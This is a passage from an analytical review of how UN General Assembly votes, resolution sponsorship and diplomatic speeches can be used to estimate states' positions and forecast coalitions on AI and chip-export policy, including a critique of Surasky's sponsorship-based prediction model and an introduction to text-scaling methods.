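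The economists next sorted the quarter of countries with the highest scores into a US-aligned bloc and the quarter with the lowest into a China-aligned bloc, and treated the rest as nonaligned. Using 2023 scores instead of 2021 ones changed the bloc of 48 per cent of countries. Switching to economic votes changed the bloc of 31 per cent. Starting the data in 1990 instead of 1946 changed it for only 2 per cent, which is good evidence that the long Cold War record doesn't distort recent positions.

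Much of the 48 per cent probably comes from the fold in the scale. On the published 2021 scores, the rule puts Chile, Costa Rica, Paraguay, Peru and the Philippines in the China-aligned bloc and leaves Russia and Cuba among the nonaligned. On the 2023 scores, those five leave the China-aligned bloc and Russia and Cuba join it. Quarters are also relative, so a country can change bloc because countries near it on the list moved.

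Neither paper includes a version that drops only the votes on Ukraine, so neither measures how much of the movement came from them. The comparison of 2021 with 2023 mixes those votes with everything else that changed, and the economic version also drops votes on human rights, colonialism and the Middle East. Dropping only the Ukraine votes would be a fairly easy test to run.

On economic votes, many developing countries cluster around −0.6, while Iran, Cuba and Russia score around −0.4. The economists take the cluster to mean that some countries look more neutral once human rights and similar subjects are excluded, but it is at least as likely that many of these developing countries sit beyond China on the scale, which is not a neutral position.

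### Effects on trade, finance and policy

Airaudo and colleagues then asked whether trade fell more between blocs than within them after the invasion, using data on trade in goods from 2001 to 2023. Their model compares each pair of countries with its own past and filters out anything that affected a country's trade with all its partners in a given year. They measured financial ties by the percentage of a country's foreign stocks and bonds that it holds in each partner. They measured policy by counting entries in the Global Trade Alert, a database of government actions that discriminate against foreign firms, such as tariffs, subsidies, sanctions and export controls.

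| Votes used to sort countries | Trade between blocs, relative to trade within | Portfolio holdings between blocs | Discriminatory measures between distant pairs, relative to aligned pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All votes, 2021 positions | −11.8% | Small fall, weak evidence | +3%, not significant |
| All votes, 2023 positions | −24.1% | No clear change | +33% |
| Economic votes, 2021 positions | −9% | No clear change | +3%, not significant |
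| Votes since 1990, 2021 positions | −12% | Small fall, weak evidence | +30% |

Trade between blocs fell in all four versions. The fall more than doubles with 2023 positions, and Russia's reclassification is likely part of the reason. Russia's collapsing trade with Europe counts as trade with a nonaligned country under the 2021 scores, but as trade between rival blocs under the 2023 scores. The difference between the 2021 and 2023 results is largest in medium-technology goods, which include petroleum products, and the economists suggest sanctions on Russia as the reason.

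The 11.8 per cent figure is the better guide for a forecaster, because nobody in early 2022 could have sorted countries by how they would vote in 2023, after reacting to the war. The economists reasonably recommend the 2023 positions for measuring current realignment, but that describes what has already happened.

High-technology trade fell least, by 9.3 per cent in the baseline, compared with 15.2 per cent for low-technology goods. The category covers chemicals, machinery and vehicles as well as computers, so the figure is weak evidence about advanced chips in particular. The economists attribute the difference to how much faster buyers can replace a textile supplier than a supplier of complex equipment.

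They also sorted pairs of countries by the distance between them, leaving out the United States and China. The baseline trade effect was then no longer statistically significant. Economic votes, which had given the weakest result, now gave the strongest, a fall of about 11 per cent.

The finance results are all fragile. The baseline effect disappears when the economists leave out financial centres such as Ireland and Singapore, which hold money on behalf of investors elsewhere. One reason may be the United States, which votes differently from almost every other country but is central to their investments. When the economists removed it and sorted pairs of countries by their economic votes, holdings between countries that vote differently fell by a clear 2.5 per cent. Voting differently from the United States at the UN doesn't seem to stop governments and firms from relying on American markets,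 and the same could be true of American computing power.

In the policy results, switching from the full record to votes since 1990 changes the classification of only 1.6 per cent of pairs, yet raises the estimated effect from 3 per cent to 30. The two versions that find an effect also fit the data much less well, with a pseudo-R² (a rough measure of fit) of 0.43 against 0.61 for the other two. Reclassifying so few pairs can hardly explain that gap. The versions may differ in some other, unreported way, and it would be unwise to base a forecast of export controls on them until somebody reruns the analysis. The data also leave out measures taken by the European Union as a body.

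### Missing votes

Ideal points come only from the votes states cast, so it matters which states are absent and why. In *Your Silence Speaks Volumes*, Coggins and Morse (2022) examined recorded votes from 1990 to 2014, found absence rates of about 10 per cent, and traced many of the absences to two non-random causes.

One reason states miss votes is debt. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that owes two full years of dues loses its vote unless the Assembly accepts that the state could not control its failure to pay. The problem grew when peacekeeping costs pushed total dues from about $1 billion in 1990 to $4 billion in 1995. The minimum share was 0.01 per cent, so even the poorest members owed around $400,000 in 1995. UN reports named 54 countries as facing a voting ban at some point in the period. Nearly half of the cases in which a country missed more than half of a year's votes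 coincided with trouble under Article 19. Being in arrears raised the chance of missing any given vote by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model.

Countries are still being barred from voting. In January 2022 the Secretary-General listed eight that were about to lose their votes, including Iran, Sudan and Venezuela. Venezuela has no alignment score for 2023. Other countries have scores based on very few votes. South Sudan, which missed 80 per cent of the votes in 2024, moved from −0.99 in 2021 to −0.27 in 2023, a change that a small number of recorded votes could easily produce.

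States also miss votes on purpose, which Coggins and Morse call strategic absence. They count an absence as strategic if the state voted on something else that day, and about 3 per cent of all their observations fit this definition. In March 2014 the Assembly condemned Russia's referendum in Crimea by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, and more than 20 members did not vote. Israel was one of them, and its absence irritated Washington and pleased Moscow. A State Department official told the researchers that the permanent members of the Security Council quietly encourage such absences, and that Washington generally counts it as a win when a government takes its advice to stay away.

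When the United States and Russia voted on opposite sides, states near the Russian end of the scale were less likely than usual to skip the vote, while those in the middle or nearer the United States were more likely to. Some support for the United States therefore goes unrecorded. Coggins and Morse re-estimated the US ideal point twice, once counting strategic absences as abstentions and once as votes with the United States, to show how counting them differently changes the estimate.

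The ideal point model handles absences fairly well. It treats an absence as missing information, which is better than counting it as half an agreement, and its smoothing between years keeps one missed vote from moving a state far. When the State Department marked a vote as important, the chance of a strategic absence rose by only about half a percentage point among states that aren't US allies, and fell by a similar amount among allies. The definition of strategic absence also includes innocent cases, such as a delegate who left the room.

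Some recorded absences also change after the vote. A delegation can tell the UN secretariat how it meant to vote, which alters the record but not the result. Heraty and Kilby, in *Understanding Vote Switching in the UN*, note that older datasets sometimes gave the original vote and sometimes the corrected one. Most corrections come from states that had failed to vote, and some of the others result from confusion. On 24 December 2024, for example, the Assembly took 66 decisions in two and a quarter hours, and the United States twice voted yes on paragraphs it had meant to oppose.

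### Groups, aid and threats

A state with nothing at stake in a resolution often votes with its group, and groups tend to avoid subjects that would split them. Heraty and Kilby review the evidence that money also matters. Since 1983, US law has required the State Department to identify key votes each year, and the American aid agency to consider them when it allocates money. Several studies find that Washington buys votes with aid, and countries vote with the United States more often on key votes than on others. In a 2013 study, Dreher and Jensen found that governments moved towards the United States on key votes after a change of leader, and much less on the rest. (Häge and Hug's doubts, from the previous section, concern the opposite direction, whether a state's votes earn it aid.)

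Threats can also change how states vote. In December 2017 the Assembly rebuked the United States for recognising Jerusalem as Israel's capital. President Trump had threatened to cut aid to states that supported the text, and the American ambassador had written to most delegations. In *Two Ways Trump May Attack the UN*, Coggins, Hong and Morse (2025) count 128 votes in favour, 9 against, 35 abstentions and 21 absences. They find that support was sharply lower than for an earlier text on the same subject.

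Votes cast under pressure can still help forecast AI coalitions if the same pressure would also work on AI policy. If Washington can use aid to change a government's UN vote, it may be able to change that government's position on chip exports too. The vote is misleading if changing the chip export position would take a different amount of aid, since a government that changes its UN vote for a little aid may not give way on chip exports at all. Pressure also concentrates on a few key votes, which have little effect on a position estimated from about a hundred.

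### Washington since January 2025

Since President Trump returned to office, the main problem has been a change in how the United States votes, rather than the noise discussed so far around positions that mostly change slowly. On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States voted with Russia against a European-backed resolution on the war. The resolution passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions (Semafor, *US splits with European allies over UN Ukraine resolution vote*, 2025). Another 16 states were absent.

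Semafor's *Global powers pivot toward China, report shows* (2026) summarised Focaldata's analysis of the votes, which found that European countries in particular were less and less aligned with Washington and that diplomats from fast-growing economies were voting more with China. Erik Voeten, who maintains the ideal point database, disputed that these trends show the world moving towards China. His reply, Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026), compares how each country voted on resolutions that come back every year. The United States changed its vote on 12 of them in 2025, more than in any previous year, while 104 countries, including the main American allies, changed none and most others changed one or two. In Trump's first term, the United States changed 4 votes in 2018 and 3 in 2019.

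This is the best recent argument for using ideal points instead of simple agreement rates, because you can't tell from agreement rates whether Washington or its allies changed position.

The American ideal point is now so extreme that, according to Voeten, the model would push it "all the way into outer space", though the article gives no figure. Israel and Argentina are closest to it, and Hungary and Paraguay have also moved in its direction.

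Some of that distance comes from votes that reveal almost nothing about other countries. Hotspots Magazine's *US blocks UN human rights measures calling them woke* (2026) reports that the United States cast the only no vote on two humanitarian texts in December 2025. The Swiss FDFA list has many similar tallies, including 150 to 1 for International Coffee Day, though it doesn't name the state that voted no. Such votes hardly affect the estimates for the states that voted yes, but they do affect the lone dissenter's. The model fits each solitary no vote a little better the further out it places that state, and only the assumption that positions change gradually limits how far the estimate moves.

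An outlier can also affect the other states' positions. If a modeller rescales each year's positions to a standard deviation of 1, moving one of 193 states from 2 to 10 shrinks every gap between the others by nearly a fifth.

It is also unclear what the new American votes mean. In its explanation of its December votes, reproduced in Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025), the United States said it was "not walking away from the multilateral system" and wanted the UN to return to its core mission. Voeten notes that it opposed a text on rural poverty because of "problematic language". Vote-based estimates put a no vote over wording or the UN's role on the same scale as a no vote over nuclear weapons, though the first is much less useful for forecasting positions on chips.

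Some recent votes don't fit a one-dimensional scale. In 2026 the Assembly reappointed the UN human rights chief by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions. The United Nations lists the ten as Argentina, Burkina Faso, Israel, Mali, Nicaragua, Niger, North Korea, Russia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States. The states at the two ends of the scale voted no and those in between voted yes. The ideal point model assumes that the chance of a no vote only rises or only falls along the scale, so it treats such a vote as mostly noise. The split between Washington and Europe over Ukraine follows a similar pattern, so the scale may not capture the most important recent change among the states that a US-led coalition would need.

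Other governments have also reacted, and not always by moving away from Washington. Clingendael's *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster* (2026) reports that 141 states voted for pro-Ukrainian resolutions just after the invasion and 79 did in December 2025. The December text had a different subject, human rights in occupied territory, so the drop overstates how much governments' positions changed. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Power politics and the fear factor* argues that the American reversal made it risky to condemn Russia and that some countries gave up principled positions to protect themselves.

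### Measuring distance from a moving point

Many forecasts would use a state's distance from the United States as a stand-in for its willingness to join a US-led agreement. If the United States moves outward along the line and no other state moves, every other state's distance grows by the same amount. Their order stays the same, so a forecast that only ranks states is unaffected. But a forecast with a fixed threshold, fitted to data up to 2024, would predict that hardly any state joins.

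The effect is more visible in the alignment score. Suppose the United States had moved away from China, from its 2023 position, by half the distance between them. Japan's score would fall from 0.03 to −0.32, the Netherlands' from 0.23 to −0.18 and the United Kingdom's from 0.73 to 0.16, without any of the three changing a vote. A map of these scores would show three close American partners moving towards China. The figures are an illustration based on the published scores, not an estimate for 2025.

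A forecaster can work around these shifts by using each state's own ideal point instead of its distance from the United States, or by measuring distance from likely core members such as Japan and the Netherlands. Averaging positions over several years reduces the weight of one crowded agenda or one missed session, but an average reacts slowly to real changes. Argentina scored −0.89 in 2021 and −0.46 in 2023, so an average of those years would have placed it well on the Chinese side of the midpoint, two years before it became one of the two states closest to the United States.

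## Sponsorship of resolutions as evidence when there is no vote

All of these adjustments require votes, but two of the most prominent UN texts on AI passed without one and so provide no data for an ideal point model. The General Assembly adopted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265), led by the United States, on 21 March 2024. It adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311), led by China, on 1 July.

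The UN publishes who sponsored resolutions even when there is no vote, and sponsor lists cover far more of the Assembly's work than votes do. Seabra and Mesquita (2022), in *Beyond roll-call voting*, followed 2,518 drafts from 2009 to 2019 and found that the Assembly adopted 53 per cent without a vote and voted on 29 per cent. Votes also over-represent the subjects on which the United States is in the minority, as IGCC, a University of California research institute, points out.

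### What a signature can mean

Seabra and Mesquita distinguish two motives for sponsoring a resolution. A government may want the resolution to have an effect, or it may want to build a relationship with the states behind it. The second motive is common because resolutions are not binding. Some governments that execute prisoners have supported texts against the death penalty.

China co-sponsored the American AI resolution and the United States co-sponsored the Chinese one, an obvious exchange of courtesies. After the Chinese resolution was adopted, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters he was "very appreciative of the positive role" Washington had played, according to Fortune (2024). Bloomberg (2024) described the resolution as largely symbolic and as part of a tug of war between the two countries. Each co-sponsorship is therefore weak evidence of which AI rules the sponsor would accept.

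A state may also sign a draft as a favour to a powerful partner. Seabra and Mesquita tested for this by recording, for every state and every draft, whether the United States, France, the United Kingdom or China had signed earlier. An earlier American signature had more influence on NATO members and on states that relied heavily on American aid or trade than on other states. For France and the United Kingdom, trade and EU membership had this effect but aid did not, and former colonies were less likely to follow. The effects for China were in the expected direction but were not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

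The same analysis suggests that an early American signature discourages other states from signing. Part of this effect is probably an artifact of the coding, because a state that signs at the same time as the United States doesn't count as following it. The cases labelled "United States first" therefore include too few keen signers.

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Morocco sponsored 1,406 of the 2,518 drafts and Tuvalu sponsored 88, a difference that reflects the size of their missions in New York at least as much as their opinions. Delegations almost never withdraw a signature, and did so only 31 times in the whole period.

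The order of signing helps to separate these motives. A state that helps to launch a draft presumably cares about it more than one that adds its name on the day of adoption, when a hundred others already have. Seabra and Mesquita built this into a weight for each state and draft:

Weight = 100 × priority / number of final sponsors

Each sponsorship is weighted by priority, which is 3 for an original sponsor, 1 for a state that joins at the last opportunity and 2 for anything in between. Computer algorithms applied to the links between states that sponsored the same drafts found two groups, North and South, when the weights were ignored. With the weights, they found four: 85 mainly African, Caribbean and Pacific states, 61 centred on Europe and North America, 38 centred on the Middle East and the Non-Aligned Movement, and 10 mostly former Soviet ones. These four groups matched shared membership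 of international organisations better than groups derived from S scores or ideal points did. That is encouraging for forecasting blocs, but many of these organisations are regional, so some of the match may just reflect geography.

### Ideal points from sponsorship

Mesquita, Martins and Seabra (2022) used the same dataset to estimate the first ideal points based on sponsorship, in *Estimating ideal points from UN General Assembly sponsorship data*. They scored each state 3, 2 or 1 on each draft by the rule above, or 0 if it never signed. They then fitted the Martin and Quinn model with the same kind of smoothing over time as the vote-based estimates. Because they used no bridging resolutions, a change in the agenda can move the estimates. They also warn that some differences from the vote-based scale may come from the method alone.

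A more basic difficulty is that a missing signature may mean opposition, indifference or a delegate too busy to sign, whereas a no vote expresses opposition. Eduardo Alemán and colleagues raised this problem in 2009 for the US and Argentine legislatures. Scott Desposato and colleagues later tested two common methods of estimating legislators' positions from sponsorship, using simulated data where they knew the true positions. With enough bills, the estimates were accurate overall but poor at identifying the legislator in the middle. Middle positions matter most to a forecaster interested in undecided states.

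One dimension was enough for the sponsorship data. It cut errors by about 60 per cent compared with always guessing the commoner choice on each draft. As with votes, a smaller, mostly Western group sits on the positive side and a larger group, mostly from the South, on the negative side. The big differences are in who stands at the ends and who stands in the middle:

| | Vote-based scale | Sponsorship scale |
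| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive end | United States, Israel | European states |
| Negative end | Syria, Iran, Cuba | Mozambique, Guinea-Bissau and other active members of large Southern groups |
| Near the middle | Few states | United States, Israel, small island states |

The United States scores near the middle because it sponsors few drafts. It sponsored 575 in the period and Israel 465, against an average of about 875. Kiribati, which has a tiny diplomatic service, sponsored 489. States that sponsor few drafts stay close to zero, and the more a state sponsors, the further it moves towards one end or the other. Chairing a group has a similar effect, because the chair appears as lead sponsor on the group's drafts. Austria's score rose while it was leading the EU group.

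Mesquita and colleagues therefore interpret the scale as an inclination towards multilateralism, with the EU at one end and the Group of 77 at the other. A state's distance from zero correlates at 0.56 with an index of political globalisation that counts things like embassies, treaties and peacekeeping. For positions based on votes, the correlation is at most 0.27.

This makes the scale a poor measure of closeness to Washington. It may better predict which states take part in a new multilateral process, which is a large part of what AI declarations call for. The researchers acknowledge that group membership alone predicts most positions and that the estimates are too static to capture short-term change.

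Their estimates also stop in 2019, before any of the AI resolutions, but the raw data for an update exist. *United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (2024), a dataset from the German foreign policy institute SWP, includes authorship for every resolution up to January 2025. In *What do I need to say to get your signature?*, Mesquita (2024) added the wording of more than 7,000 documents from 2000 to 2020 and examined which changes to a draft attract new sponsors.

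### Who sponsored the AI texts of 2024

The evidence for the AI resolutions is their lists of sponsors. The following counts come from the UN's records, with each state counted once because some names appear twice. The Netherlands and South Korea led the third, resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024).

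| Resolution | Original sponsors | Joined later | Total | Notable absentees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 78/265, US-led | 55 | 68 | 123 | Russia, Iran, Belarus, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Mexico |
| 78/311, China-led | 28 | 115 | 143 | India, Mexico, Argentina, Lithuania, Philippines, North Korea |
| 79/239, military AI | 22 | 43 | 65 | China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, South Africa |

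The sponsor totals for the first two texts are weak evidence of which side states are on, because 104 states sponsored both. Another 19 sponsored only the American text, 39 only the Chinese one, and 31 neither. The 39 include Russia, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela and Belarus, which looks like a familiar camp. The 19 include India, the Philippines, Argentina and Lithuania, but none of the countries a chip coalition would need most. Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United Kingdom sponsored both texts.

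Timing separates them better, since all four sponsored the American draft from the start and the Chinese one only later. Of the 55 original sponsors of the American draft, 51 eventually signed the Chinese one, but only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia did so at the start. Early sponsors also did more than sign. In the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published by the EU's diplomatic service, the United States spoke for 54 co-sponsors, 40 of them present in person. Seabra and Mesquita's formula gives an original sponsor of the American draft a weight of 2.4 and China, which signed it late, a weight of 0.8.

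Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a tendency towards a North–South split in these early lists. That fits the Chinese list well, since it has no European states and no members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. It fits the American list less well, because ten African states, Brazil and Singapore were on it from the start. Each text also led to a "Group of Friends", a loose circle of supportive governments. The United States and Morocco lead a group of about 70 states, and China and Zambia lead a group of about 80. Zambia was also an original sponsor of the American text.

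Natorski also describes Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus as consistent opponents of AI resolutions at the UN, but of the four, only North Korea is absent from all three sponsor lists. Iran was an original sponsor of the Chinese text, and Russia and Belarus became sponsors later.

Some absences do look political. Eleven UN members had diplomatic relations with Taiwan in mid-2024, and not one of them sponsored the Chinese text. Five (Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay) had sponsored the American one. The other six sponsored neither, and as most are very small, lack of staff could explain them just as well. Lithuania, which had fallen out with Beijing over a Taiwanese office in Vilnius, was the only EU member missing from the Chinese list. (Both comparisons are between public lists and do not come from a published study.)

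The military text did go to a vote, which allows a rough check on what a missing signature means. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, so at least 94 states voted yes without having sponsored it. The seven states that voted no or abstained were all non-sponsors, but they were only seven of 128, so a missing signature was a very weak sign of opposition.

Sponsorship can also go out of date quickly. The United States was an original sponsor of the military text in October 2024. In November 2025 it voted against the successor, arguing that the text might lead to centralised control of the technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

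### Surasky's exercise

In the December 2025 blog post *Politics, Technology, and Trade*, Surasky tried to predict which of the 193 UN members engage with AI governance at all, using sponsorship of the American and military resolutions as evidence. A state scored 1 for presenting a draft, 0.5 for co-sponsoring it, 0.25 for adding its name at adoption and 0 for none of these. Surasky combined each state's scores for the two resolutions, then separated states at 0 or 0.25, which barely participate, from those at 0.5 or above.

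The predictors cover digital infrastructure, e-government and AI readiness; democracy, the rule of law and civil liberties; trade dependence on the United States, China and the EU; and membership of groups such as the Group of 77, BRICS, the G20, the OECD and the EU. A decision tree, which sorts states by a series of yes-or-no splits, reached 77.6 per cent accuracy. A random forest, which combines many trees, reached 74.1 per cent, and a tree that used only the trade variables reached 62 per cent. Digitalisation, e-government, democracy, the rule of law and AI readiness mattered most in the forest, and bloc membership mattered less. Surasky concludes that a state's domestic capacity shapes its role in AI diplomacy more than its alliances do.

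The write-up doesn't give the share of states in each class, which is needed to compare these figures with the base rate. A reader can reconstruct the shares from the sponsor lists, but the result depends on how Surasky combined the two scores, which is uncertain. If the scores are added, 81 states count as engaged and 112 do not. If only a state's higher score counts, 60 are engaged and 133 are not. Adding fits the description better because it can produce the 0.75 that Surasky mentions.

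| Method | If scores add up | If the higher score counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict "barely participates" | 58.0% | 68.9% |
| Surasky's decision tree | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Surasky's random forest | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Surasky's trade-only tree | 62% | 62% |
| Predict "engaged" for EU and OECD members only | 77.2% | 80.8% |

The tree beats the naive forecast clearly on the first reading and by a smaller margin on the second, where the trade-only tree does worse than the naive forecast. The last row weakens the conclusion more, because a rule that uses only membership of the EU or the OECD in 2024 does about as well as the full tree, or better. This rule has the advantage of hindsight, since it was tried on lists that were already public, but it is one crude rule compared with a whole set of indicators.

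EU and OECD members are nearly all well connected and mostly democratic, so once a tree has split states by digitalisation, splitting them again by EU membership adds little. The tree would therefore rank bloc membership as secondary even if it were the real cause. With only 193 states and predictors this closely related, the exercise can't separate the effect of bloc membership from that of capacity.

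Surasky doesn't mention an out-of-sample test either, but the published scores suggest that 58 states were held back for one. No whole number of correct answers out of 193 gives 77.6 per cent (150 would give 77.7), while 45, 43 and 36 out of 58 give exactly the three published figures. Holding back 58 states would also be a common choice, since that is about 30 per cent of 193. This is only an inference, but if it is right, the scores are more trustworthy than they look and also much less precise. The tree and the forest would differ by only two states, and the tree's accuracy would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

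The bigger limitation for forecasting coalitions is that the exercise measures how much states engage, not which side they take, and covers only texts led by the United States and its partners. Because it leaves out the Chinese resolution, China scores 0.25 for its late signature on the American text and is classed as barely participating, although its own resolution passed three months later with 143 sponsors. By the same scoring, 21 of the 28 original sponsors of the Chinese text count as barely participating. Many of them, such as Burundi, Eritrea and Syria, are neither digitally advanced nor democratic, so including that text would probably weaken the link between engagement and capacity.

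The predictors also include no measure of how states vote at the UN. Adding ideal points from 2023, which predate both resolutions, to Surasky's public dataset would show whether a state's voting record predicts whether it signs an AI text early, after controlling for its wealth and institutions.

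## Estimating state positions from diplomatic speeches

Speeches sometimes show what a government wanted from an AI resolution, which a list of sponsors does not. Political scientists use text scaling to place governments on a scale based on the words or stances in their speeches, much as they do with votes. This is appealing for AI because governments talk about it at the UN far more often than they vote on it, but counting a government's words is much easier than working out what it supports.

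### What speeches can add to votes

Governments choose their own subjects in the General Debate, but they can vote only on texts that somebody has put forward. In 2014, for example, Antigua and Barbuda used its speech to complain that the United States had ignored a World Trade Organization ruling ordering it to pay the islands compensation, a grievance that would be unlikely to show up in voting records.

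Speeches can also reveal a quarrel between states that vote alike. *Disunited Nations?* (2018), which combines votes and speeches in one network to look for blocs, gives the example of Greece and Turkey in 1974, the year Turkey invaded Cyprus. Their votes pointed to broadly similar foreign policies, as one would expect of two NATO members, but their speeches were openly hostile.

A government's tone can change before its policy does. In 2012 President Obama told the Assembly that a nuclear-armed Iran could not be contained. A year later he offered diplomacy and said that Washington was not seeking regime change. Baturo and colleagues note that the two governments were holding secret talks, which led to an interim nuclear deal. A forecaster could have treated the 2013 speech as a fairly good early sign of the deal.

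Mahmood's (2020) doctoral dissertation examined when a government's speeches reinforce its votes and when they hedge against them. Hedging was more likely where coercion was more likely, such as between a very powerful state and a weak one. Speeches tended to reinforce votes between rivals, between democracies and on controversial issues. If the same holds for AI, speeches should provide more information that voting records lack for small states that depend on the United States than for its democratic allies.

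### The speech collections

*Words to unite nations* (2024) describes the full General Debate corpus, which has grown since Baturo and colleagues released it in 2017 and contains more than 10,000 speeches from 202 countries, dating back to 1946. Anyone can search it by country, topic, word or year on the UN Speeches website. The speeches cover states more completely than votes do, partly because states that lose their vote over unpaid dues can still speak. According to the United Nations, 189 of the 193 members spoke in the 2025 debate.

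The texts have their own problems. Every speech is in English, which for most non-English speakers means the UN's official translation, so word counts partly reflect translators' habits. The UN library holds the speeches from before 1992 as poor images of typed pages, which software had to convert into text. The average speech also fell from about 8,200 words in 1970 to about 1,450 in 2014, so a government with a dozen subjects to cover may give AI only two sentences.

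A state's measured position can also change because a different person gives the speech, a source of noise that votes don't have. Where the first release records the speaker's post, 44 per cent were heads of state or government, 49 per cent were their deputies or foreign ministers, and most of the rest were ambassadors. *Who Speaks, Who Leads*, which covers speeches from 1970 to 2025, finds that in recent decades women who spoke for democracies were less hawkish than men, while democracies led by women gave more hawkish speeches.

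Two large collections cover speeches in the Security Council. The University of Konstanz's *Text as data* project gathered 65,000 speeches from 1995 to 2017, and *The Security Council in Its Entirety* (2025) covers every public transcript from 1946 to 2024, with more than 100,000 speeches and 87 million words. Because the Council has only 15 members at a time, a researcher can follow permanent members such as Russia and China almost month by month but has much less text for states such as Paraguay and Togo.

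### Scaling against reference texts

Wordscores, which Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry published in 2003, starts from texts whose positions the researcher already knows, or decides. The researcher gives one reference speech a score of +1 and another −1, then scores each word by how much more often it appears in the first than in the second. If F is the share of a speech that a word makes up, the word's score is:

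Score(word) = (F₊ − F₋) / (F₊ + F₋)

A new speech gets the average score of its words, weighted by how often it uses each. Here is an invented case in which each speech contains only four different words:

| Word | Reference A (+1) | Reference B (−1) | Word score | Speech C | Speech D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| innovation | 40% | 10% | 0.6 | 30% | 10% |
| sovereignty | 10% | 40% | −0.6 | 10% | 20% |
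| security | 30% | 30% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| development | 20% | 20% | 0 | 40% | 50% |

Speech C scores 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.12, and speech D scores −0.06. The scores are close to zero because every speech is full of words that both sides use. Reference A itself scores only 0.18 by the same arithmetic, so C is two thirds of the way from neutral to A.

To undo this squeeze, the original method stretches the new scores until they are spread as widely as the reference scores. C then gets 1.03, slightly beyond A's +1, and D gets −0.97. But the stretch depends on which speeches are scored together. Adding a third speech, E, that is 40 per cent innovation, 40 per cent security and 20 per cent development lowers C's score to about 0.3, even though C's text is the same. Agreement scores have a similar problem, because they can change when no government has changed its position.

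Baturo and colleagues applied Wordscores to the 2014 General Debate, setting the American speech at +1 and the Russian speech at −1. They removed very common words, cut the others to their stems (so that "economy" and "economic" count as one) and dropped rare ones. They then mapped the world by how close each country's vocabulary was to the American or Russian speech. They offered the map as a demonstration and didn't test it against anything. Mitra (2024), in *Words that matter*, used the same method on 7,533 statements from 1975 to 2018 to study whether what countries say affects the aid they receive. Donors decide on that aid, so it isn't a measure of the speaker's own commitments.

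The choice of reference texts largely determines what the scale measures. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so the words that best separate the two reference speeches from that year probably have more to do with Ukraine than with anything relevant to chips. If a new American speech were used as a reference each year, every other state's score would also shift whenever the United States changed its vocabulary.

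Wordscores also ignores word order. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A speech demanding global governance of AI would use nearly all the same words, so Wordscores would place the two speakers close together.

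### Scaling without reference texts

Wordfish, published by Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch in 2008, needs no reference texts. It works much like the ideal point model, with words in the place of resolutions, and estimates everything from the table of how often each speech uses each word. For speech i and word w:

Expected count = exp(αᵢ + ψ_w + β_w θᵢ)

α adjusts for the length of the speech and ψ for how common the word is overall. θ is the speaker's position, and β measures how strongly the word separates speakers. If "sovereignty" has a β of 0.5, a state at 1 uses it about 2.7 times as often as a state at −1 in a speech of the same length. If β is 0, position makes no difference to how often the word is used. The program starts with guesses for the word parameters, estimates the positions from them, re-estimates the word parameters from the positions, and repeats until the estimates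 barely change. As with votes, the researcher has to work out afterwards what the scale means.

*Data Innovation for International Development* (2017) lists uses of Wordfish on European integration in the European Parliament, austerity in Ireland, and energy policy inside Swiss parties. In each case the texts dealt with one subject, so differences in wording had a good chance of reflecting differences in position. The General Debate covers many subjects. According to UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023), a UN team that ran software over 178 speeches from 2023 found that African states mentioned Africa more than any other topic. An unsupervised scale of whole speeches would probably reflect geography more than positions on AI. A researcher could scale only the passages on AI, but that would leave two sentences per state, which is very little text.

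Correspondence analysis, the other unsupervised method that Baturo and colleagues used, produces several dimensions. The first captures as much of the variation in word use as a single dimension can, the second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Baturo and colleagues interpret the positions as mostly showing which subjects each government stresses relative to the others, and they cite a theory that political parties differ mainly in what they choose to emphasise. That may describe the General Debate well, since hardly anyone there argues against peace or development, but governments do disagree about the substance of AI policy.

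### Topic models

A topic model can measure what a speech emphasizes. It treats each speech as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. The standard version, which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, assumes that the speaker produces each word by drawing a topic from the speech's mixture and then a word from that topic. The program estimates the topics and mixtures that best account for the words in the speeches. The researcher chooses the number of topics and names each one based on its most probable words.

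The result is a set of topic shares for each speech, such as 30 per cent on development and 3 per cent on technology. Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017), in *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, used similar language-processing methods to identify the main development topics in speeches from 1970 to 2016, then examined which country characteristics are associated with raising them. *The Security Council in Its Entirety* applies a newer tool, BERTopic, which groups passages by meaning as well as by shared words.

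For AI, topic shares would show which governments care enough about the subject to give it some of their limited speaking time. That is useful for predicting who will take part in a new process, which is roughly what Surasky tried to predict from sponsorship. It is much less useful for predicting which side a government will take, because a president who wants the UN to regulate AI and one who wants it to stay out can give the subject the same share of a speech.

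### Comparing speeches as vectors

A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers that a neural network learns from the words that usually appear nearby. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. A variant called Doc2vec does the same for whole documents.

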